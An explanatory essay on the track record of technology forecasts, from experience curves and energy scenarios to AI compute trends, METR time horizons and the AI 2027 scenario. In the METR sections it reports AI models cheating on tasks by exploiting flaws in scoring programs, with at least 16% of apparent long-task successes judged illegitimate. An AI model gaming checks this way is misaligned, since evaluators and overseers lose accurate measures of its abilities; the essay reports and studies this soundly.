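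Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

Wright's law had an advantage in these tests because researchers gave it the actual production figures for the years it was forecasting. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) did the same for 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and still found that the two laws performed about equally well. They explained that Wright's law can do much better only if production has grown unevenly, because a forecaster can then see how costs respond to fast and slow growth. When production grows at a constant rate, the formulas for the two laws' errors are identical.

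Trend lines forecast well over short periods when the record is long. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of these methods, describes a test in which researchers fitted Moore's law to the number of transistors on processors from 1970 to 2014. Their forecast range covered all the actual figures up to 2018. But the forecast covered only four years, drew on 44 years of data, and concerned the industry where the law originated.

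### Trend lines against experts

An accurate trend line is most useful where experts' forecasts would have been less accurate. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert and trend-based cost forecasts for six energy technologies. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, in which researchers ask specialists for a central estimate and a range. The trend-based forecasts came from four models based on Moore's or Wright's law, using only the data available when each forecast began. They checked both sets of forecasts against actual costs in 2019.

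The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from the institute of one of the researchers, adds that the models' central forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The experts' main failing was overconfidence, since they gave narrow ranges around estimates that proved wrong.

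But in five of the six cases, costs fell faster than either method predicted. Governments had increased their support for clean energy, which a trend line fitted to earlier years could not reflect. The sample is also small, covering six related technologies over at most ten years, and the researchers warn against concluding that models usually beat experts.

Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Where a technology is too new to have a trend, experts may be the only source. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a way to use their knowledge without asking them to predict a price. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each site, and researchers then look up how fast costs fell for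 similar technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, between 83% and 100% of the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs.

### The energy scenarios that missed cheap solar power

Governments have mostly relied on scenarios from large computer models of the energy system, rather than on trend lines or surveys of experts. They have relied most on the scenarios of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes a *World Energy Outlook* almost every year. These scenarios repeatedly underestimated renewables.

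Xiao, Junne and colleagues (2021) report in *Plummeting costs of renewables* that the world's solar capacity grew by an average of 38% a year between 1998 and 2015, while the IEA kept projecting 16% to 30%. Over ten years, capacity grows 25-fold at 38% a year but only 4.4-fold at 16%. The researchers also compared the cost assumptions in 20 scenarios from various organisations with real costs, and found that virtually all underestimated how fast costs were falling. Five studies assumed that onshore wind would cost more in every year to 2050 than it did in 2018.

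One cause of these errors was that the IEA assumed linear growth for solar and wind when the data pointed to exponential growth, as shown in earlier work cited by *Historical Variation of IEA Energy and CO2 Emission Projections* (Fazendeiro and Simões, 2021). Extending the exponential trend would have produced better forecasts. Forecasters may also have had a social reason to be cautious. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz, in *is solar power getting cheaper*, that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80% fall in cost in ten years, even though the cost of solar had fallen that much.

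The IEA can argue in its defence that the scenarios Fazendeiro and Simões examined include only policies already in law. They project what would happen if governments passed no new laws, and governments then passed some. That excuses an occasional miss, but it is less convincing when nearly all the misses are in one direction and officials treat the figures as forecasts.

Second, the models did much better on slower-moving totals. World energy use grew by 43% between 1994 and 2010, and six outlooks had projected 35% on average. Carbon dioxide emissions grew by 47%, compared with a projected 44%. The projections were badly wrong where growth was exponential, as with China's energy use, which grew by 161% instead of the projected 62%.

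Trend extrapolation has also produced a bad forecast for solar power. In their 2015 paper, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated solar energy production and found that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity in 2050. By 2023 solar's share of electricity was 5.3%, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so the extrapolation will miss by a huge margin. Jakhmola and colleagues give a 50% chance that solar's share of electricity in 2050 will be between 14.5% and 29%, so the IEA's figure may turn out to be reasonable.

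Farmer and Lafond had warned that they had no good error estimate for this forecast and that production deviates from exponential growth more than costs do. A cost can keep halving for decades without reaching a limit, but a market share cannot exceed 100%, and new power plants also need land, permits and grid connections.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred predictions

The energy studies test numerical forecasts, but people also want to know which inventions will arrive. In 1967 Herman Kahn, the pioneer of scenarios, and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they called "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with experience in science and industry to grade the list.

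In Muehlhauser's (2016) *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, each judge rated every prediction from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A prediction passed if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. The best included the widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for digging.

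Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the list. Their wording is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser noted that they gave a second list of "less likely" innovations roughly even odds, give or take a factor of five. That range goes up to 83%, so they must have given the main list a higher probability. If they had given every item 92%, their Brier score would have been about 0.94, much worse than the 0.5 they would have scored by giving every item 50%.

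Albright sorted the predictions into nine fields, and those about computing and communications were the most accurate. Albright attributes this to strong, self-sustaining trends in these fields. As chips became cheaper, more people could afford to experiment with them, and their inventions created demand for still better chips, whereas hibernation technology had no similar feedback to lower its cost.

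In *the future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay argues that anyone in the 1960s who extrapolated recent trends would have expected far too much progress in transport, medicines and new materials, and too little only in electronics. Airliners, for example, became much faster between 1930 and 1960 but then stopped getting faster.

Kahn and Wiener's list is therefore weak evidence about curve-fitting. Most items came from judgement, and a smooth curve for computing power doesn't show that businesses will use computers. Still, the success of the list's computing predictions suggests that a prediction is safer when a measurable trend makes the predicted technology cheaper every year. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reaches a similar view after finding that the lists of breakthrough technologies published by MIT's *Technology Review* had a poor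 record. It suggests watching for rapid, sustained improvement instead of exciting science.

### Which technologies get into the record

For their hindcasts, Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if they could find at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data. An invention that failed after three years would not qualify, so the results provide little evidence about how often a promising young trend continues.

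Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no clear improvement, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. That makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but they chose which to remove using each technology's whole history. A forecaster in 1970 would not have known that nuclear power would show no clear improvement, and might have confidently extended a falling cost curve.

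The remaining sample is also unbalanced. Long series produce far more forecasts than short ones, and the price of American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for about a fifth of the forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond checked that giving every technology equal weight didn't change the main results. But reweighting can't make up for missing industries, and 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals, plastics and metals.

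Other flaws probably make the forecasts look worse than they were. For example, a television from 1950 and one from 1970 count as the same product in the data, though the later one was much better.

The period the data covers is a more serious problem. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so those series stop just before the oil crisis that Shell's planners were warning about. Many of the chemicals are made from oil or gas, and the series don't test how well the trend lines would have forecast their prices through 1973.

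## Extrapolating AI progress from compute, benchmarks and task length

Farmer and Lafond had 79 years of data on the price of American milk. The best-known chart of AI progress starts in 2019, yet forecasters use it to help predict something much harder, when AI will change the economy. They usually do this in three stages. First, they measure what goes into a model, mainly computing power, for which there is plenty of data. Next, they estimate how well such a model will do on tests. Finally, they decide what test result would mean that AI had become transformative, and they have no data for that stage.

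### From computing power to performance

Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. For a language model, the total is roughly 6 × N × D. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A scaling law relates these quantities to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one to the results of several hundred training runs:

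loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss to 1.81. No amount of compute can remove 1.69 of that loss, but the rest falls by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12.

Companies use scaling laws to plan large training runs from small ones. But nobody can work out from a loss of 1.81 whether the model can debug a program. Because these laws are about predicting text, they also don't cover reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or letting models reason at length before they answer. Developers have put much more compute into both since 2024.

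Better algorithms also get more out of the same hardware. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) multiplies training compute by these gains to get "effective compute". If a company triples its training compute in a year and finds methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute grows ninefold.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra used compute to forecast transformative AI for Open Philanthropy. Her "biological anchors" model had four steps:

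1. Use biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Reduce that requirement each year as algorithms improve.
3. Project how much compute the richest developer could buy each year, given falling hardware prices and growing budgets.
4. Find the year in which the developer can afford the requirement.

The first step gave a very wide range of estimates. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, then 30 years of learning, or about 10⁹ seconds, takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding up the computation done by the brains of all our ancestors, back to the first animals with neurons, gives about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra gave most of the weight to figures in between, based on how much data a neural network of roughly brain size might need. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

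The lowest anchor, based on a human lifetime, was too low. GPT-4, released in 2023, used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training, about twenty times that anchor's figure, and did not transform the economy. Cotra had given the anchor little weight, so its failure is only weak evidence against her forecast.

The second step had a much larger error. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Anson Ho and colleagues later estimated that the requirement for language models had been halving about every eight months. Over six years, halving every two and a half years cuts the requirement about fivefold, while halving every eight months cuts it 512-fold. If Ho's rate continued and also applied to transformative AI, a forecaster who accepted all of Cotra's biological assumptions would have overestimated the compute needed in 2026 by a factor of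 about a hundred. The assumption about algorithms did more to make the date too late than the brain estimates did, although critics argued mostly about the brain estimates.

Cotra's recent writing points to much earlier dates. In November 2026 she wrote that a naive extrapolation of progress at Anthropic implied superintelligence within a year.

### Benchmarks and combined indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a score. The trend in scores is hard to extend because they can't go above 100%, and in practice they level off sooner. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 programming problems from real software projects. Epoch AI ran many models on it and found that at least one of them had solved 87% of the problems. Other analyses suggest that 5–10% of the problems are faulty. Once the best models solve nearly all the sound problems, a better model can score only slightly higher.

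Epoch AI deals with this by combining benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI introduced in October 2025, uses at least four scores for each model and draws on more than three dozen benchmarks. Some models have taken both an old, easy test and a new, hard one, so their results show how the difficulty of the two tests compares. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics tests:

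chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time. If a is 1, a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty answers correctly 73% of the time, and a model two units above answers correctly 88% of the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

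Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The highest score rose from 136.6 in September 2024, for OpenAI's o1-mini, to 162.5 in June 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch's straight-line fit to the leading reasoning models rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason before answering. If the highest score rose from Fable 5's at 14 points a year, it would reach about 176 in June 2027.

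Small differences on this scale mean little because the models' ranges overlap. The 90% range is 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for the previous leader, GPT-5.5 Pro. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, also argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size. Nobody knows, for example, whether going from 150 to 155 is as big an improvement as going from 160 to 165. The index can therefore rank models quite well and still be a poor guide to whether progress is speeding up. It also gives forecasters no way to choose the score at which AI becomes transformative.

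### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizon is measured in a more intuitive unit, hours of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the metric in March 2025. The AI Futures Project called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*).

METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks with the same instructions the AI gets. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the length is two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses experts' estimates instead.

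An AI model then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check the runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

In this formula, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and s is the steepness of the curve. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a steepness of 0.86 has a 96% chance of completing a one-hour task, 80% for an eight-hour task and 20% for a 200-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore eight hours. If the curve held at very high success rates, its 99% horizon would be about 12 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

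The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an AI can work unattended. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon means an average success rate of about 50% on two-hour tasks, but the rate varies widely from task to task. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

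### Doubling times in 2026

In January METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The choice of starting year therefore affects the doubling time more than the choice of tasks does. Starting in 2019 gives a doubling time of more than six months, while starting in 2024 gives three months. The new tasks also changed the estimated horizons of individual models, cutting the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

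By then the test had too few long tasks to measure the best models well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating is also a problem on the longest tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours illegitimate.

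Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's test in November with longer and more open-ended tasks, and warned that the models' abilities were becoming harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Keeping the test hard enough for new models is becoming expensive. To time two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work.

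Outsiders have checked how much the results depend on METR's choices. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and a plausible systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

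In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As a result, progress through the easier range looks faster than it really is.

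### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours and a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. That is 250 times as long, or about eight doublings (2⁸ = 256), which would take 56 months if each doubling takes seven months and 32 months if each takes four.

The next table starts from a work week (40 hours) in November 2026. The last row assumes, as in the earlier example, that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

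| Threshold | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | 32 months | 63 months |
| A year of work, with 80% success | 8.0 | 29 months | 56 months |

At the faster rate, a forecaster who sets the threshold ten times too low gets the date wrong by only a year. People who disagree widely about how good AI must become can therefore give similar dates, provided they agree that this is the right trend to extrapolate.

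The weak step is assuming that task length is the right trend to extrapolate, and more data on task length won't settle whether it is. METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that AI can do every job. The professionals it timed were new to each task, so they took longer than someone who already knew the project would. The tasks come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that nobody has written down.

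Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its effects on the economy. To predict those effects from a 2,000-hour horizon, a forecaster has to assume that long software tasks are representative of most valuable work, that companies will adopt the models quickly, and that nothing else, such as laboratory experiments or regulation, will cause delays. None of these assumptions comes from the curve. Forecasters usually respond by arguing that AI only has to automate AI research, which is mostly software, and that the resulting models will handle everything else. This leaves much less to assume, but AI research also takes judgement about which experiments to run. The AI Futures Project has added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up developers' work, which at least use evidence from outside the tests.

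### How short-range AI forecasts have done

Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2030, but some forecasts made about a year ahead have been scored. In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the survey's median answers with the results.

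| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
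| Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for the tests were good. Two were almost exact, and the forecasters expected large gains on every test. The starting scores for programming and mathematics include a jump that OpenAI's o3 made while the survey was open, and some people answered before that jump. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

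Respondents were enthusiastic about AI, but their largest error was underestimating its revenue. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, as the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

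The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. These forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.52, about what someone would get by answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge skill. Epoch AI adds that superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and biology experts had also badly underestimated how much AI could help people with biology.

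The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next year and grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025 that it has graded, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. That is 48% correct, or 57% if partial hits count as half. The 2025 predictions did worst on full hits, with two out of ten.

A rate of 48% may be respectable, because most of the predictions named a specific and unusual event. But the predictions didn't include probabilities, so nobody can tell whether the authors were overconfident, and they grade their own predictions. They did better on what companies would build and sell (75%, counting partly correct predictions as half) than on investment or geopolitics (38% each). Many of the events they got wrong happened later than predicted. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone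 would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but it took longer.

Forecasts of the time horizon have missed in both directions. Early in 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt saw good arguments for very fast progress, which could have brought an eight-hour horizon by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he reported that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but without very large jumps. Cotra instead underestimated progress. In January 2026 she forecast a 24-hour horizon at the end of the year, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. By March she already thought this forecast looked much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The work-week horizon that METR reported in November is at the very top of her range.

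METR's own trend lines can take the same test. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes when it came out in late November 2025. Almost exactly a year later, the three doubling times on the new tasks give these results:

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon, 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days (trend from 2019) | 19 hours |
| 131 days (trend from 2023) | 36 hours |
| 89 days (trend from 2024) | 89 hours |
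| METR's new figure | about 40 hours |

The middle line came very close, while the line fitted to the newest data was too high by a factor of two and the line fitted to the longest record was too low by the same factor. The comparison is rough, because METR changed its tasks in between and "about a work week" is imprecise. It also covers only one year, and nobody could have known in advance that the middle line would be the most accurate.

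### Do test results carry over to real work?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the charts badly overstate what AI can do. OpenAI and Google have released data on how their models perform on internal research tasks. Naam compared these results with the METR horizons predicted from the same models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the predicted horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, while Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

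Part of this gap may come from how the horizon is measured, because real work includes tasks that nobody could do as asked. If a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed only 80% of the time, and an imperfect one would have no 80% horizon. The 26.7-hour figure is also Naam's reconstruction from another index, not a METR measurement.

Other evidence, however, supports the general point. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on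 Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can most easily train a model by reinforcement learning where a computer can check the answer, so one would expect AI to advance faster in coding and mathematics.

For a forecaster, whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. If real work always lagged by a factor of 33, it would be five doublings behind. At the current rate, that would make every forecast date 18 months later but leave the growth rate unchanged. Naam says that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the horizon for real work is growing at a different rate, and the test trend is the wrong one to extend. Four months of data from one company can't settle this. Revenue from customers also makes it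 hard to believe that the gains exist only in tests.

### Several curves fit the same data

Epoch AI tried eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, including its own index and METR's time horizon. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the later data, mainly over the next six months, and compared the errors. On three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well. Epoch concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

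This has little effect in the short run but a large one later. For example, task length must double eight times to grow from 8 hours to about 2,000, with a doubling time that starts at four months.

| Pattern | After 3 doublings | After 8 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 11 months | 23 months |
| Every doubling takes four months | 12 months | 32 months |
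| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 13 months | 46 months |

After about a year, the three patterns differ by only about a month, which is too little to detect when a single horizon may be wrong by a factor of two. By the end they differ by almost two years. The first pattern also has the absurd implication that infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months.

METR fits a constant doubling time because that matched the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It has seen no sign of a slowdown, so it doesn't use an S-curve, though early data would look much the same whether or not growth later leveled off.

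### What if the inputs slow down?

Training compute can't triple every year forever, because the chips and electricity would eventually cost too much. Suppose training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so that effective compute grows ninefold, and that this makes the horizon double every 3.6 months. If training compute stopped growing, effective compute would only triple each year, which is half the speed on a log scale. The horizon would then double every 7.2 months, and going from a work week to a work year would take 41 months instead of 20. It would probably take even longer, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

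One reply is that AI itself may become the missing input. METR spent months studying Anthropic from the inside. It found that capabilities have been advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

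Cotra works out how much AI must be helping for this to be true. Let c be the yearly growth from training compute and s the growth from better algorithms, both on a log scale. Total growth is c + s. If the total doubles while c stays the same, algorithmic progress has to rise to 2s + c, which is 2 + c/s times its old rate. If compute had been contributing between half as much as algorithms and an equal amount, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra rounds this to 2 to 3 because nobody knows how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

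In her simple model, researchers' labour and compute for experiments contribute equally to new algorithms. Progress then grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have become 4 to 9 times more productive. Good ideas also run out faster when people find them faster, which raises her guess to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of 12. The match is encouraging, but people are bad at judging how much a tool speeds them up, and a different assumption about experiments would change the estimate a lot.

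Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in the same month that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up from AI, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. A few weeks later, however, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building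 its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

Both statements can be true, because if ideas get harder to find each year, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its index on a straight line. A steady trend in Google's index is therefore only weak evidence that AI contributes little to research there, but it is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's doubling is happening everywhere.

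## Dated scenarios of AI progress and how they have been graded

Extrapolating a trend can predict when AI will reach a given test score, but not how a government would react. Dated scenarios are meant to cover both in a single story. Their milestones, such as how much computing power the leading company has, come from trend lines. The events in between come from wargames, expert advice and the writers' own judgement.

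The best-known example is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over its programming early in 2027 and helps it build superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it all again. They also used about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The final version has two endings, one in which the race to build stronger AI continues and one in which it slows down.

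### Two earlier texts

Kokotajlo had posted a shorter scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He correctly expected models that reason step by step, heavier use of computing power when models answer questions, sweeping controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. His later team selected these successes and said he got many other things wrong, so the list doesn't show what share of his predictions came true. He expected AI propaganda to be more effective than it has been. The newsletter Second Thoughts later counted this error against *AI 2027*, though the prediction came from the 2021 scenario.

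Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, in June 2024. He expected larger training runs and better algorithms to each multiply effective compute by about 3.2 a year, or about tenfold together. Extending that trend, he found it "strikingly plausible" that models would be doing an AI researcher's job by 2027. He also used his judgement of how states behave to predict an arms race between the United States and China, and an American government project to build advanced AI by 2027 or 2028.

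### The model behind *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo chose 2027 as the scenario's date before the detailed model that supports it existed, because 2027 was then his median estimate. By the time the scenario came out, his median had moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept the old date because 2027 was still the year he thought most likely, and "because it would be annoying to change".

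The model forecasts when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends METR's time horizon at 80% success:

1. Start in early 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years of work, and his fellow forecaster Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.
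3. Choose a curve. The forecasters split most of their probability about equally between an exponential and a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.
4. Bring the date forward to allow for AI's help with AI research.

On the faster curve, n doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, so the total never exceeds 45 months, however large n gets. The table gives the waiting times before the adjustment in step 4.

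| Horizon needed | Doublings | Exponential curve | Faster curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (250 hours) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| Ten years of work (20,000 hours) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold for how good AI has to be is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. That puts their dates more than two years apart on the exponential curve, but eight months apart on the faster one. Choosing the faster curve therefore removes most of the threshold's effect on the dates, so the choice needs strong evidence.

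The team preferred its other method, "benchmarks and gaps". This starts from the date when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench and adds the estimated time needed to get from there to doing the real job.

### The critique and the reply

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal (2025) examined the forecasting code and found little support for the faster curve. The forecasters had treated the 10% figure as exact, though it strongly affects the result. Because the curve reaches infinity on a fixed date, the starting point hardly matters. When a Reddit user reran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date for superhuman coders was still mid-2026, though the median was 2035.

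titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in early 2025 was going 66% faster than in 2022, though Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%. In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, the write-up showed an S-curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that each forecaster had chosen by hand. The write-up did list those dates in a table, which titotal overlooked at first.

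The most embarrassing discovery was that no version of the model had produced a curve shown on the scenario's website. The smooth curve appeared with METR's data and ran up to 2027, and Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, had called a version of it "AI 2027's prediction". Lifland compared the curve with real runs of the simulation and agreed that it did not represent them.

titotal then fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's data, and they matched it almost equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached a few months. There were only 11 data points, and the full model had at least nine adjustable parameters.

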